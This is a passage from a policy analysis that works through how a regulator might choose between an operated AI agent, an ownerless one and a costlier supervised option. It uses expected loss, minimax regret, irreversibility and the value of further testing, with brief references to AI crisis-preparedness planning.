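In the payment example, the regulator could vary both λ and the probability of "repair needed", lowering the probability of "risk understated" by whatever she adds to "repair needed". She would then look for the values at which A's expected loss falls below B's.

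| Probability of "repair needed" | A is better than B when λ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8 |
| 5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.65 |

People can use this table without agreeing on λ. For example, if nobody proposes a λ above 0.5, B has the lower expected loss in every row. The analysis may also suggest a better design. B fails mainly because nobody can repair it, so she could ask whether a firm might be on call only for emergencies, which should cost less than C's full-time operator.

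Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply the approach to governments. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. For their pilot, they collected scenarios for four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. They varied three features of each threat to get eight scenarios, and rated how much various government capabilities would help.

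Mengesha and colleagues then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of them. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to decide the outcome of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions helped in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system helped in 32 per cent. If this pattern held up, governments could start on some preparations before agreeing on how cautious to be. But the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they do not rely on the specific ranking.

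The method depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American list of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. The method may also leave several reasonable options without identifying the best one. That is acceptable in a planning exercise that can continue next year, but less helpful to a regulator who has to decide on an application within days.

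### Who may set λ?

Manski recalls a long-standing view in economics, expressed by Paul Samuelson, that society should decide what counts as welfare and economists should work out the consequences. On this view, an analyst can report that B has the lower expected loss when λ is below about 2.45, but has no authority to set λ at 2.

A client who risks only her own money can set her own λ. Suppose she has a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000, an expected loss of $100, and would pay up to $150 for full insurance. She would then pay $1.50 to avoid each dollar of expected loss, so her λ is 0.5. For a λ of 2.45, she would have to be willing to pay $345. A λ estimated this way is a minimum, because what she would pay for insurance leaves out the value of an explanation.

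Companies are poorly placed to set λ for other people. The operator of A gains from a high value, which makes ownerless rivals look worse, and anyone promoting B gains from a low one. A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, has a better claim to set it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers consult the public and seek guidance from regulators when they set a risk tolerance.

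Regulators already give some harms extra weight. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* valued preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003, and preventing a death from cancer at twice that. Doubling the value of wholly unanswered harm would mean setting λ to 1. The expected loss would then be $2.09 million for A and $1.40 million for B, so B would still be the better choice. The cancer figure is a precedent for such a weight, but not evidence of how large λ should be. HSE says that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing, for example, the death of a child with that of an elderly person. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends values based on evidence and supports further studies of how they vary with context. Nobody appears to have done such a study for harm without an answerable party.

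The size of λ matters much less under the other rules. Under minimax regret, the regulator prefers A to B once λ exceeds about 0.08, and under minimax loss she prefers A for any positive λ. Because the choice of rule may matter more than the value of λ, a regulator who cannot get agreement on λ should publish the result for a range of values and say which rule she used.

### Irreversible harm

The loss formula treats $50 million that clients can recover the same as $50 million of permanent damage, apart from the effect on u. HSE demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly where the consequences could be irreversible or harm future generations.

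When harm is permanent, even a known operator can put little of it right. If this raised the unanswered share under A from 0.1 to 0.6, A's expected loss would be $4.18 million, about twice B's. Control therefore matters more relative to accountability as harm becomes harder to repair.

The decision may also be irreversible. The regulator can order A's operator to shut it down, but she can't withdraw B once it is running on a network that nobody operates. Suppose the true state becomes clear after a year. If she starts with A, she expects to lose $2.28 million in the first year and $1.61 million in the second, when she can pick the better design for whichever state she is in, for a total of about $3.9 million. If she starts with B, she is stuck with it and expects to lose $4.1 million over the same period. She should therefore start with A, even though B has the lower expected loss in any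 single year on present evidence. If she could withdraw B, starting with B would be better, with an expected two-year loss of about $3.7 million.

This argument for A depends on her learning which state she is in. If she learned nothing, two years of A would cost $4.6 million.

### When is more testing worth its price?

More information is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Without more information, the regulator chooses B and expects to lose about $2.07 million a year. If she knew the true state first, she would choose A when the tests were right or a repair was needed, and B when the tests understated the risk. Her expected loss would then be about $1.61 million, so perfect information is worth at most $460,000 for one year's decision.

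She can get all of that value without identifying the exact state. A is the better choice in two of the three states, so she only needs to know whether the tests understate the risk. She could investigate this by having experts attack an agent with wide permissions under realistic conditions. A test that revealed only whether B had a fault needing repair would be worth $360,000. If that test caught 80 per cent of such faults and gave a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, its value would fall to about $230,000.

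Simply watching A in use would teach her little. If A ran for a year without a major failure, the probability that its tests had understated the risk would fall only from 45 to 44 per cent, because even a system with a 6 per cent yearly risk of major failure usually gets through a year without one. After ten clean years, the probability would still be about 35 per cent. To learn more within a year, she would need records of near misses and the results of deliberate attacks on A.

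Delay also has disadvantages. If an agent would save its clients $3 million a year, holding it back for two months would cost them $500,000, more than perfect information is worth for one year. But if she expected to keep the same design for three years, the information could be worth up to $1.38 million. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision.

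A good fallback makes testing less valuable. If C were available for an extra $1 million a year, the regulator would choose it, and perfect information would be worth only $220,000.

### How much is Option C worth?

If A and B cost the same, each rule sets a different limit on what the regulator should pay for C.

| Rule | Choose C if its extra yearly cost is below | Otherwise choose |
|---|---|---|
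| Dominance | $0.6m | Use another rule |
| Expected loss | $1.33m | B |
| Minimax regret | $2.1m | A |
| Minimax loss | $2.7m | A |
| 5% ceiling on p in every state | Any price the service can bear | No agent |

If C costs less than $0.6 million extra, it has the smallest total loss in every state, so the regulator needs no further rule. At $1 million, C no longer dominates, but the other four rules still select it. At $2.3 million, expected loss selects B, minimax regret selects A and minimax loss selects C.

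The rules could be combined as in HSE's framework, which applies limits to the gravest risks and mostly weighs costs against benefits below them. A regulator of agents could set a ceiling for catastrophic or irreversible harms, because a low expected loss or an operator's ability to pay offers little reassurance about them. For ordinary financial losses, a strict 5 per cent ceiling seems too blunt, because it would forbid A and B however useful they were. Expected loss is a better starting point for these, provided the regulator checks whether the answer holds under reasonable changes in λ and in the probabilities.

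In this example it does not, because a shift of about three percentage points in one probability reverses the choice between A and B. She therefore has good reason to consult minimax regret as well, and to give weight to whether she can undo the decision. If C cost $2.3 million extra, she could reasonably allow A on the condition that its operator reports near misses and narrows the agent's permissions if near misses become too frequent. She could not allow B on the same terms, because nobody could accept such a condition on its behalf.
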